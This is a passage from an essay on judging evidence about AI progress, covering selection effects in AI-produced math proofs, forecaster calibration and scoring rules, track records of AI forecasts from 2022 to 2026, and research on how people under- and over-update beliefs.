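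They do have to guess with the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved it in 88 hours. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) describes a dispute over where the method came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the problem after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

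Who deserves credit for the proof is a separate question from what it shows about AI. Suppose a strong system had a 20% chance of finding the proof unaided and an ordinary system had a 2% chance, and that giving them the method would have raised those chances to 60% and 30%. An unaided proof would then be 10-to-1 evidence that the system is strong, while an aided proof would be only 2-to-1 evidence.

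If an observer can't tell whether the system had help, the right ratio is well below the midpoint of the two ratios. If they thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of help, the proof favours the strong system by 2.5 to 1. Even a 10% chance of help reduces the ratio from 10 to 5, because help greatly raises the ordinary system's chance of producing the proof.

Good records can reduce that suspicion. OpenAI released hundreds more mathematical results in October and said that most came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). A single prompt leaves little room for human guidance, although it could still contain a valuable hint. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

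### Successes chosen from many attempts

In early August 2026, OpenAI presented solutions to ten problems. It said nobody had made progress on the main result for any of them in at least a decade. It had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. A user of the mathematics site Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500.

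The missing number doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct. A single valid proof shows that an AI system can solve at least one such problem. But to predict whether it will solve the next one, you need to know how often it fails.

Suppose the system solves either 10% or 1% of such problems. Each success favours the higher rate by 10 to 1, and each failure favours the lower rate by 1.1 to 1. Ten successes without a failure would be overwhelming evidence for 10%, but about 240 failures would cancel them. If the rumour of 500 attempts was right, the results strongly favour 1%. If OpenAI had continued until it had ten solutions, it could have made the same announcement at either rate, so the ten successes alone would not be evidence for one over the other.

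OpenAI disclosed more in October. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised statistics on attempted problems, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that there were about 4,000. The 722 manuscripts covered 372 problems, so the model produced a result on about 9% of those it tried. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, which means about 6% of the attempted problems were counted as fully solved.

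Errors made little difference to this rate. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. They contrast the 9% with a 45% success rate that OpenAI had announced earlier. Both could be accurate, since a success rate depends on which problems the developer chooses.

Selection also affects how much computation a result appears to take. The company's average is about as much as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful subscription service, but that average covers only the successes. If the unsuccessful attempts used the same amount, the total was about 32 hours for each problem with a result, which is still very little. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the most celebrated result in the release, did not come from the standard procedure, so the average doesn't show how much computation it took.

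Solving a problem that people named in advance removes much of this uncertainty. Imagine a system with an independent 1% chance of solving each of 100 famous problems. It has a 63% chance of solving at least one, but only a 1% chance of solving the one an observer picked beforehand. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, made this argument about the Riemann hypothesis. After earlier results, people could reasonably ask whether AI was "selectively picking off" problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem they had most often named as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

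Häggström had intended to cite a 2019 post by Scott Alexander as another example of someone naming the Riemann hypothesis, but found on rereading it that Alexander had instead written about P versus NP, the still-open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. People who would have been equally impressed by either proof should allow for having had two chances to be impressed. The second chance at most doubles the probability of the surprise, so it weakens the evidence by no more than one bit. Picking the best of several hundred unnamed problems would weaken it much more.

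In August, Anthropic had also disclosed Claude's earlier failure on this problem. Claude then turned to a related question, where mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie on Riemann's line, and raised this to 67.2%. The failed attempt makes the later success slightly less surprising, because the company had more than one try. But a few attempts at one chosen problem reduce the surprise much less than one attempt at each of 4,000 problems would.

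### "It was easier than expected"

Häggström reports that after the Riemann proof, someone on X suggested that a problem solved "sooner than we expected" may simply have been easier than expected. Häggström calls such arguments mostly "cope", but this one deserves an answer. People judged the hypothesis hard mainly because mathematicians had failed to prove it since 1859, and a problem's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines.

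An AI's proof can still be evidence that AI is stronger, even if the problem was easier than experts believed. Suppose an observer gives a 20% chance that AI is strong rather than moderate and, independently, a 20% chance that the problem is easier than believed. They estimate the chance of a proof this year as follows.

| | Problem as hard as believed | Problem easier than believed |
|---|---|---|
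| Strong AI | 10% | 80% |
| Moderate AI | 0.5% | 20% |

After a proof, the probability that the problem was easier rises from 20% to 77%, and the probability that AI is strong rises from 20% to 58%. If mathematicians then established beyond doubt that the problem had been easier, the observer should still be 50% sure that AI is strong. Most of the update would disappear only if moderate AI were almost as likely as strong AI to solve the easier problem. If moderate AI's chance of solving it were 60% rather than 20%, the probability of strong AI would be 25% instead of 50%.

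One way to judge how easy the problem was is to see how far mathematicians can shorten the proof. The explanation that Claude produced is more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge wrote that it contains far more mathematics than he had imagined necessary. Both would be surprising if mathematicians had overlooked a simple trick. But Alpöge also expects others to simplify it massively, and researchers simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. A short proof with familiar methods would greatly strengthen the case that the problem was easier than expected.

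Another test is to give the problem to weaker models that have not seen the proof. If they solve it with similar guidance and computation, it didn't require strong AI. Claude's failure in August suggests that the problem was not easy then, but the later attempt had better ideas to start from. Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz describes, begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with a more general form of the hypothesis on 16 November. A fair trial would therefore also give the August model the October result. If it then succeeded, the problem would have become easier only because another AI system had done part of the work, which would be little reason to think less of AI.

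Results on other problems provide the broadest evidence, because anyone can misjudge a single problem. Leech and colleagues report that the October release included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as most important. If all 90 were easier than mathematicians thought, the natural conclusion is that mathematicians consistently overestimate how hard problems are for AI, which would make further surprises more likely.

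Nate Soares, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar point in reply to the post on X. He accepted that the hypothesis might have been easier than expected, but wrote that it was then "maybe time to worry" that radically more efficient AI algorithms would also be easier to find than expected. Such algorithms could speed up AI development.

His reply depends on whether the two misjudgements have a common cause. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that experts overestimate difficulty for AI across technical fields, rather than only for particular problems. The observer thinks there is a 40% chance that current AI could find radically better algorithms if experts make this general error and a 5% chance if they don't, or about 16% overall. If the Riemann proof was five times as likely given the general error, the probability of that error rises from 30%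 to 68%, and the probability that AI can find the algorithms rises to 29%. If experts had misjudged only this one problem, the proof would give no reason to change the estimate for algorithms.

Häggström thinks the skills overlap heavily, and Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including improvements to AI. The comparison is weakest on testing, because a computer can check each step of a proof definitively, whereas a promising training method may work in a small experiment and fail in a large one, and large experiments are expensive. Soares's worry is therefore most convincing for algorithms whose benefits show up reliably in cheap tests. For other algorithms, researchers would learn more by giving an AI system a fixed computing budget and measuring how much its new methods reduce the cost of training a model to a given standard.

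## Calibration: when surprises show that forecasters were wrong

Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning Olympiad gold. It won, but that alone doesn't make 8% a bad forecast. Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 8% to each of 100 events, about eight of them should happen. An observer who sees only one of those eight can't tell whether the forecaster was right about the rest.

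Suppose a forecaster gives 8% to each of 20 unrelated events. If they are well calibrated, they should expect one or two to happen, and the chance of five or more is only about 2%. An overconfident forecaster might say 8% about events that really happen 25% of the time. One such event coming true favours overconfidence by about 3 to 1, which isn't enough to overturn a good reputation. Five of the 20 coming true favours it by about 14 to 1.

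That figure accounts for the 15 events that didn't happen. Someone who noticed only the five that did would calculate about 300 to 1. People remember surprises better than deadlines that passed without the predicted event, so a fair test needs a list of forecasts compiled before anyone knew the outcomes.

### Brier and logarithmic scores

Researchers use the Brier score to add up results across forecasts with different probabilities. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 8% scores 0.92², or 0.846, if the event happens and 0.08², or 0.006, if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

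The logarithmic score is the surprise in bits. For a forecast of 8%, it is 3.6 if the event happens and 0.12 if it doesn't. The difference between two forecasters' totals is the evidence, in bits, in favor of the one with the lower total, so this score extends the comparison between Christiano and Yudkowsky to any number of questions.

Both scores reward honesty. If someone believes an event has probability q but says p, their expected Brier score is:

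q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the probability they state, and the second is smallest when p equals q. This works only because the penalty is squared. If it were the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, someone who believed 8% would do best by saying 0%.

The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize very low forecasts differently when the event happens. Forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get almost the same Brier score (0.980 and 0.9998), but their logarithmic scores are 6.6 and 13.3 bits. A forecast of zero gets an infinite logarithmic score. The Brier score therefore penalizes experts who called the event impossible only slightly more than those who called it very unlikely, while under the logarithmic score one disastrous forecast can outweigh hundreds of good ones.

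In AI Digest's survey for 2025, respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in several areas. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to Epoch AI, all three levels rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, and the logarithmic scores add up to 3.1 bits. Both results are slightly worse than the 0.25 and 3 bits for saying 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone, but they show how one forecast on the wrong side of 50% can outweigh two on the right side.

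A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. The yearly State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, which its authors later grade. They count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions they made from 2018 to 2025. If they had given every prediction a 48% chance, they would have been perfectly calibrated (counting partial hits as misses), but their Brier score would have been 0.25. To do better, they would have needed to say which of their predictions were more likely to come true.

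### How strongly four AI results favoured the experts

The XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, is a more demanding test because its domain experts and superforecasters gave their probabilities years in advance. Besides Olympiad gold, they forecast scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level), and QuALITY (comprehension questions about long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

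| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Evidence for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 | 1.1 bits |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 | 1.9 bits |
| All four, if independent | 0.2% | 0.003% | 65 | 6 bits |

If the four questions were independent, an observer who began by trusting the groups equally should now give the experts 98% of the weight. The superforecasters would also look badly calibrated, since they would have given this combination of results a chance of about 1 in 32,000.

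But the questions were far from independent. All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, and a forecaster who was wrong about that would probably be wrong about all of them. Suppose the experts gave a 40% chance to fast progress in general and the superforecasters gave it 10%. Suppose also that both groups agreed on how likely each result was in either case:

| Result | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
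|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.6% | 5.3% |
| MMLU | 60.6% | 1.3% |
| QuALITY | 90.3% | 12.3% |
| Olympiad gold | 21.2% | 0.2% |

These numbers are invented, but they reproduce all eight of the groups' actual forecasts. The experts' probability for MATH, for example, is 0.4 × 45.6% + 0.6 × 5.3%, or 21.4%. All four results would almost never happen together if progress were slow, so they show that it was fast. The experts had thought fast progress four times as likely as the superforecasters did, and the two groups agreed about everything else. The results therefore favour the experts by only 4 to 1, or two bits instead of six.

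Other numbers also fit the eight forecasts. If the experts had given fast progress 35% and the superforecasters 5%, the ratio would be about 7 to 1. The exact ratio depends on how closely the participants thought the questions were linked, which can't be worked out from their separate probabilities.

The superforecasters' calibration also looks less bad, because several surprises with the same cause can be little more informative than one. In the first version of the example, they gave the combination a 0.5% chance, but even someone certain of fast progress would have given it only 5.3%. Compared with that person, they lost 3.3 bits, the same as if they had given a single event a 10% chance and it had happened.

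By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Across those 38, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, beat the individual forecasters. They did so partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so this result doesn't show that extending a trend would have worked for the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat extending the trend.

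The experts were no better at predicting technology in general. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

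### Steinhardt's contest

Forecasters had already been wrong about two of these benchmarks before the XPT. In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of each June from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and more than 50% by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress.

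Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the best score on the MATH benchmark reached 50.3% in June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast. The best score on MMLU was about 68%, while forecasters had expected 57.1%. Both results were in the far upper tail of the forecasts. Scores on a video-recognition benchmark also rose somewhat faster than expected, but scores on recognising images altered to fool the system rose more slowly than expected.

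Google published its Minerva model's record score on MATH on the day the forecasts came due. If it had published a day later, the record at the deadline would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters' 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. When scores improve in jumps, a good forecast puts some probability on hardly any change and some on a very large one. One commenter on Steinhardt's article pointed out that scores on an earlier language benchmark had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Because few people had tried MATH yet, the commenter thought that even a score of 80% should have had more than a 5% chance, though they admitted they were saying this in hindsight.

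Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be, which explains part of the failure. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that his 90% interval would have had a 40% chance of including the MMLU result if there had been no limit. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, for a separate MATH forecast using software without the limit. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

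In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score that June was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). A well-calibrated forecaster's results should fall at all percentiles equally often, so neither was surprising. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that simply combining two existing methods would give 74.2%.

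Steinhardt judged that he and Metaculus had done best, followed by the XPT's experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. The middle of this ranking is uncertain. The XPT participants had forecast MATH and MMLU for 2024 and 2030, not 2023, so he compared their forecasts with newer ones on Metaculus instead of with results. In their first round, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at only 55% because they had not anticipated Minerva, while Steinhardt notes that the experts may simply have heard about it in time.

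*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, concludes from this contest that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. Steinhardt's evidence doesn't fully support the claim about researchers. His impression of experts in the first year came from informal conversations, but in the second year he had written forecasts, with a small reward for accuracy. The researchers' calibration may have improved, or they may just have been more careful when they had to write down a number.

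### Opposite errors in biology

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model, they found that it had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

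The median expert thought that this level of skill would raise the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. The result was also a considerable surprise. Someone who gave it a 50% chance within five years, and thought it equally likely in any month, would have given it about 7% within six months. Most of the 68 participants made the same error, but these weren't dozens of independent surprises, because they were all answering one question, probably from similar information. Many may have been wrong about what models could already do as well as about how fast they would improve.

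A later trial surprised forecasters in the opposite direction. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks relevant to building a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use language models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts of how many novices would complete all three main tasks.

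| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people in the first group and four in the second succeeded, too few to measure precisely how much AI helped. But chance does not easily explain the forecasters' error. If AI users had a 16% chance of success, as even the superforecasters expected, a group that size would produce four or fewer successes only about 0.4% of the time.

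The virologists were the least accurate here, although the differences between groups are uncertain because the samples were small. They greatly overestimated the novices without AI as well as those with it, so part of their error was underestimating how hard laboratory work is for beginners. A model can answer a written question about a failed experiment better than a virologist and still not give a beginner the skill to carry out an experiment. Someone who had read only the 2025 study would have expected AI to exceed the forecasts, and would have predicted the trial's results badly.

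### Forecasts for 2025 that were close

AI Digest's respondents made their forecasts around the start of 2025, for the end of that year. The five benchmarks below cover mathematics, machine learning research, everyday computer tasks, cybersecurity and programming. Revenue is annualized and combined across OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Public concern is the share of Americans who named computers or technological advances as their country's most important problem.

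| Question | Median forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Revenue | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Public concern | 2% | about 0.6% |

A calibrated forecaster's medians should be too low about half the time. Five of these seven were too low, and chance alone would make five or more too low 23% of the time, even if the questions were independent. These forecasts therefore show no sign of the consistent error that the XPT's AI questions suggested. But medians alone can't establish calibration, because they don't show how much probability a respondent gave to a result as high as 82% on Cybench.

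Epoch AI read some respondents' explanations and found that many had based their Cybench forecasts on the difficulty of the tasks rather than the existing trend, or had expected developers to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people about cyberattacks. Faulty marking, which OpenAI later found in SWE-bench Verified, may explain why the forecast for that benchmark was too high.

Respondents made their largest error on revenue. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold even from the correct starting figure. These respondents expected faster AI progress than most people did, but they still underestimated how much customers would pay for AI.

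Some forecasts were too fast. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16.

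This average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the top SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The average also depends on how it is calculated. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped similar predictions before averaging, which gave 58–66%. Without grouping, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Grouping sensibly avoids counting one cause several times, but it also gives a lot of weight to categories with few predictions.

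Progress at 65% of the predicted pace doesn't show that the authors were badly calibrated. The scenario described the course of events they considered most likely. Their median forecasts were later, because there are more ways for a development to be years late than years early. Their calibration depends on how much probability they gave to a pace this slow, which can't be determined from a single scenario.

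### When programmers expected AI to save time

The clearest example of forecasters overestimating AI comes from a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, while experts in machine learning expected a 38% reduction and economists 39%, but the tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI.

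The experts had detailed information about the trial and a financial reason to forecast carefully. METR offered each of them $50 × (1 − error²), or nothing if that was negative, where the error was the difference between the predicted and actual ratios of time without AI to time with it. The actual ratio was 1/1.19, or 0.84. An expert who expected AI to reduce time by 38% was predicting a ratio of 1.61 and earned about $20, while one who expected no effect would have earned about $49. Like the Brier score, this rule uses squared errors, so an uncertain expert did best by giving the average of the ratios they thought possible.

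After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%, though it had slowed them down. They had used it on dozens of tasks and still got this wrong, probably because nobody sees how long the same task would have taken without it. People can improve their calibration only if they find out when they were wrong, and they may not find out from everyday use of AI.

The 95% interval for the slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%, but it excluded any speedup. The programmers averaged five years of experience on projects with strict standards, so the result is weak evidence about beginners or new projects. It also soon became out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the time the returning programmers needed by about 18%, with an interval from a 38%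 reduction to a 9% increase, and the time the new ones needed by 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put people off. So the study often missed the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. If AI did save the returning programmers around 18% of their time, the original forecast of 24% was wrong for early 2025 but nearly right for late 2025.

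Forecasters commonly predict events that do happen, but later than they expected. The State of AI Report says that its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that within a year someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, but this took longer. Such a miss rightly counts against a forecaster's score, because anyone can eventually be right about a trend that continues. But an observer should draw a different lesson from it than from a forecast of something that never happens.

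### Todd's comparison of forecasters

With a longer record available by October 2026, Todd (2026) looked back over 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. As a rule of thumb, advances they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

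The best evidence for the ranking of the first three groups comes from LEAP, the monthly panel that Todd joined in August 2025. He forecast a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The top score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Most panel members expected AI to reach a time horizon of three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, meaning that it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert three hours. Models reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July.

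The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed in December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of that year. But the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous best models had solved one each, and three between them. A model with a 20% chance on each problem would solve five or more about 16% of the time, so GPT-5.2's score was less of a leap than the percentages make it seem.

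The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of over 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. Someone who shared that median and assumed the chance was the same every month would have put the probability of the Navier–Stokes solution, or anything like it, by September 2026 at about 4%. Todd had put it at 7% by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

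Todd attributes his other errors to a shared cause. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to the old one, so his forecasts were often about halfway between. But progress was likely to follow one trend or the other, so a better forecast would have had two peaks, one for each trend. It would also have reflected that if he was wrong on one benchmark, he would probably be wrong on several.

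He also realised that he had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%. When scores grow by a constant factor, it is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. That pattern has to break down as scores approach 100%, but it helps explain why forecasters so often underestimate progress on benchmarks with low early scores.

If the faster trend lasted, benchmarks, time horizons and revenue would all beat forecasts based on the slower one. Todd's examples are therefore closer to one large surprise than to a dozen separate ones. Of the five formal forecasts of his own that he lists, he says three fell inside his intervals and two missed, both by predicting progress that was too slow. If these were 80% intervals, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time.

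His ranking of company leaders has weaker support, since they rarely give probabilities and he doesn't score a fixed list of their statements. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one hit among five well-known predictions whose deadlines had passed. The misses include predictions that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, so it probably overstates how often leaders are wrong. It also grades only whether predictions came true by their deadlines, while Todd's rule is about how late they were and is hard to fail because it allows up to three times as long.

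### How general the error was

There is good evidence that almost everyone underestimated AI's benchmark scores, performance in mathematics and revenue between 2022 and 2026, despite exceptions such as SWE-bench Verified. The same is not true of its effects on people. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory, how much time it would save experienced programmers and how concerned the public would be. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic growth yet.

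Part of the difference between surveys comes from how far ahead people were forecasting, because errors about growth rates compound. If forecasters expect revenue to triple each year and it grows 4.8-fold each year, their forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year, 2.6 after two and 4.1 after three. AI Digest's respondents forecast one year ahead and the XPT's participants two or three, so the XPT group could have been much further off even if they misjudged the yearly rate no more than AI Digest's respondents did.

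The groups also differed when they forecast the same thing. AI Digest's respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, later expected only 32% by the end of 2026. But people who expect AI to transform the world soon aren't necessarily better forecasters. Within AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, yet were no more accurate overall. In a period of fast progress, a group can look skilled because it always gives high numbers. A slower period, or more questions on which the high forecast was wrong, would help to distinguish skill from a habit of forecasting high.

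Until then, someone using these groups' forecasts should only partly correct for past errors. Suppose superforecasters give a new benchmark result a 10% chance. If they consistently underestimate benchmarks, such results might happen 40% of the time, but if their past errors came from one unusually fast period, 10% may be about right. Someone who thinks both explanations are equally likely should use 25%. The small record so far would instead justify lowering forecasts of how much the next model will help novices in a laboratory.

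## How far people moved their forecasts

People can update in the right direction and still move too far or not far enough. Psychologists can measure this error in a laboratory because they decide how strong the evidence is. Nobody knows the correct update for most AI news, but there are other ways to check some forecasts people revised in 2025 and 2026.

### Bags of chips

*Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes an experiment by the psychologist Ward Edwards's group at the University of Michigan. Five students considered ten bags of 100 poker chips each, some mostly red and the rest mostly blue. They knew how many bags there were of each type, and that the main colour made up 70% of a bag's chips in half of the trials and 60% in the other half. The experimenter chose a bag at random and drew 20 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. After every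 draw, the students gave their probability that the bag was mostly red.

Each red chip drawn from a 70–30 bag has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favour of the bag being mostly red, and each blue chip cancels one red chip, so only the difference between the two counts matters. With 14 red chips and 6 blue ones, the likelihood ratio is (7/3)⁸, or about 880, and someone who started at 50% should be 99.9% sure that the bag is mostly red. When the correct answer under Bayes' rule was above 99.9%, the students said 80–90%. They answered as if the bags were much closer to evenly mixed. One student's answers for the 70–30 bags would have been correct for bags with 51–55% of one colour.

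Edwards called this conservatism. In a follow-up experiment, students who gave probabilities used only 15–31% of the evidence, measured in bits. Those who gave odds still used only about a third, so a reluctance to give probabilities near 100% can't fully explain the result. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), Edwards estimated that people needed two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should. He thought this was mainly because people understood each observation but combined them badly. To correct for this, he proposed in the 1965 report that people judge how likely each piece of evidence was under each hypothesis and that a machine do the multiplication.

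The one exception was that people usually updated too much when the evidence was almost worthless. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, also found that conservatism (updating too little) shrank as each observation became less informative.

### Too much from weak evidence, too little from strong

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, studied this exception by showing 500 people one card from either a green deck, which had more spades than diamonds, or a purple deck, which had more diamonds than spades. The participants knew how many cards of each suit were in each deck and estimated which deck the card came from. Almost everyone updated in the right direction, but participants treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was and underreacted to strong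 evidence.

An earlier version of the paper, first circulated in 2021, fits a curve to the answers. If S is the natural logarithm of the true likelihood ratio, people on average responded as if it were:

perceived S = 0.88 × S^0.76

The two are equal at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, slightly less than one bit. For someone who starts at 50%, the curve gives these results.

| True likelihood ratio | Correct posterior | Posterior from the curve |
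|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| 4 | 80% | 75.5% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 84% |

Edwards's explanation can't account for these results, because the participants saw only one card and had no other evidence to combine it with. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people know which way to update but are unsure how far, so they update by a moderate amount, which is too much for weak evidence and too little for strong evidence. The same pattern appeared when 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket is weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and stock options also moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little near the end.

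The error may also depend on what people are asked to judge. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people underreacted to evidence when they inferred an underlying state but overreacted to the same evidence when they forecast future outcomes. After a surprising benchmark score, someone might therefore update too little on whether AI methods have improved and too much on the next model's score.

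### Comparing movement with what people learned

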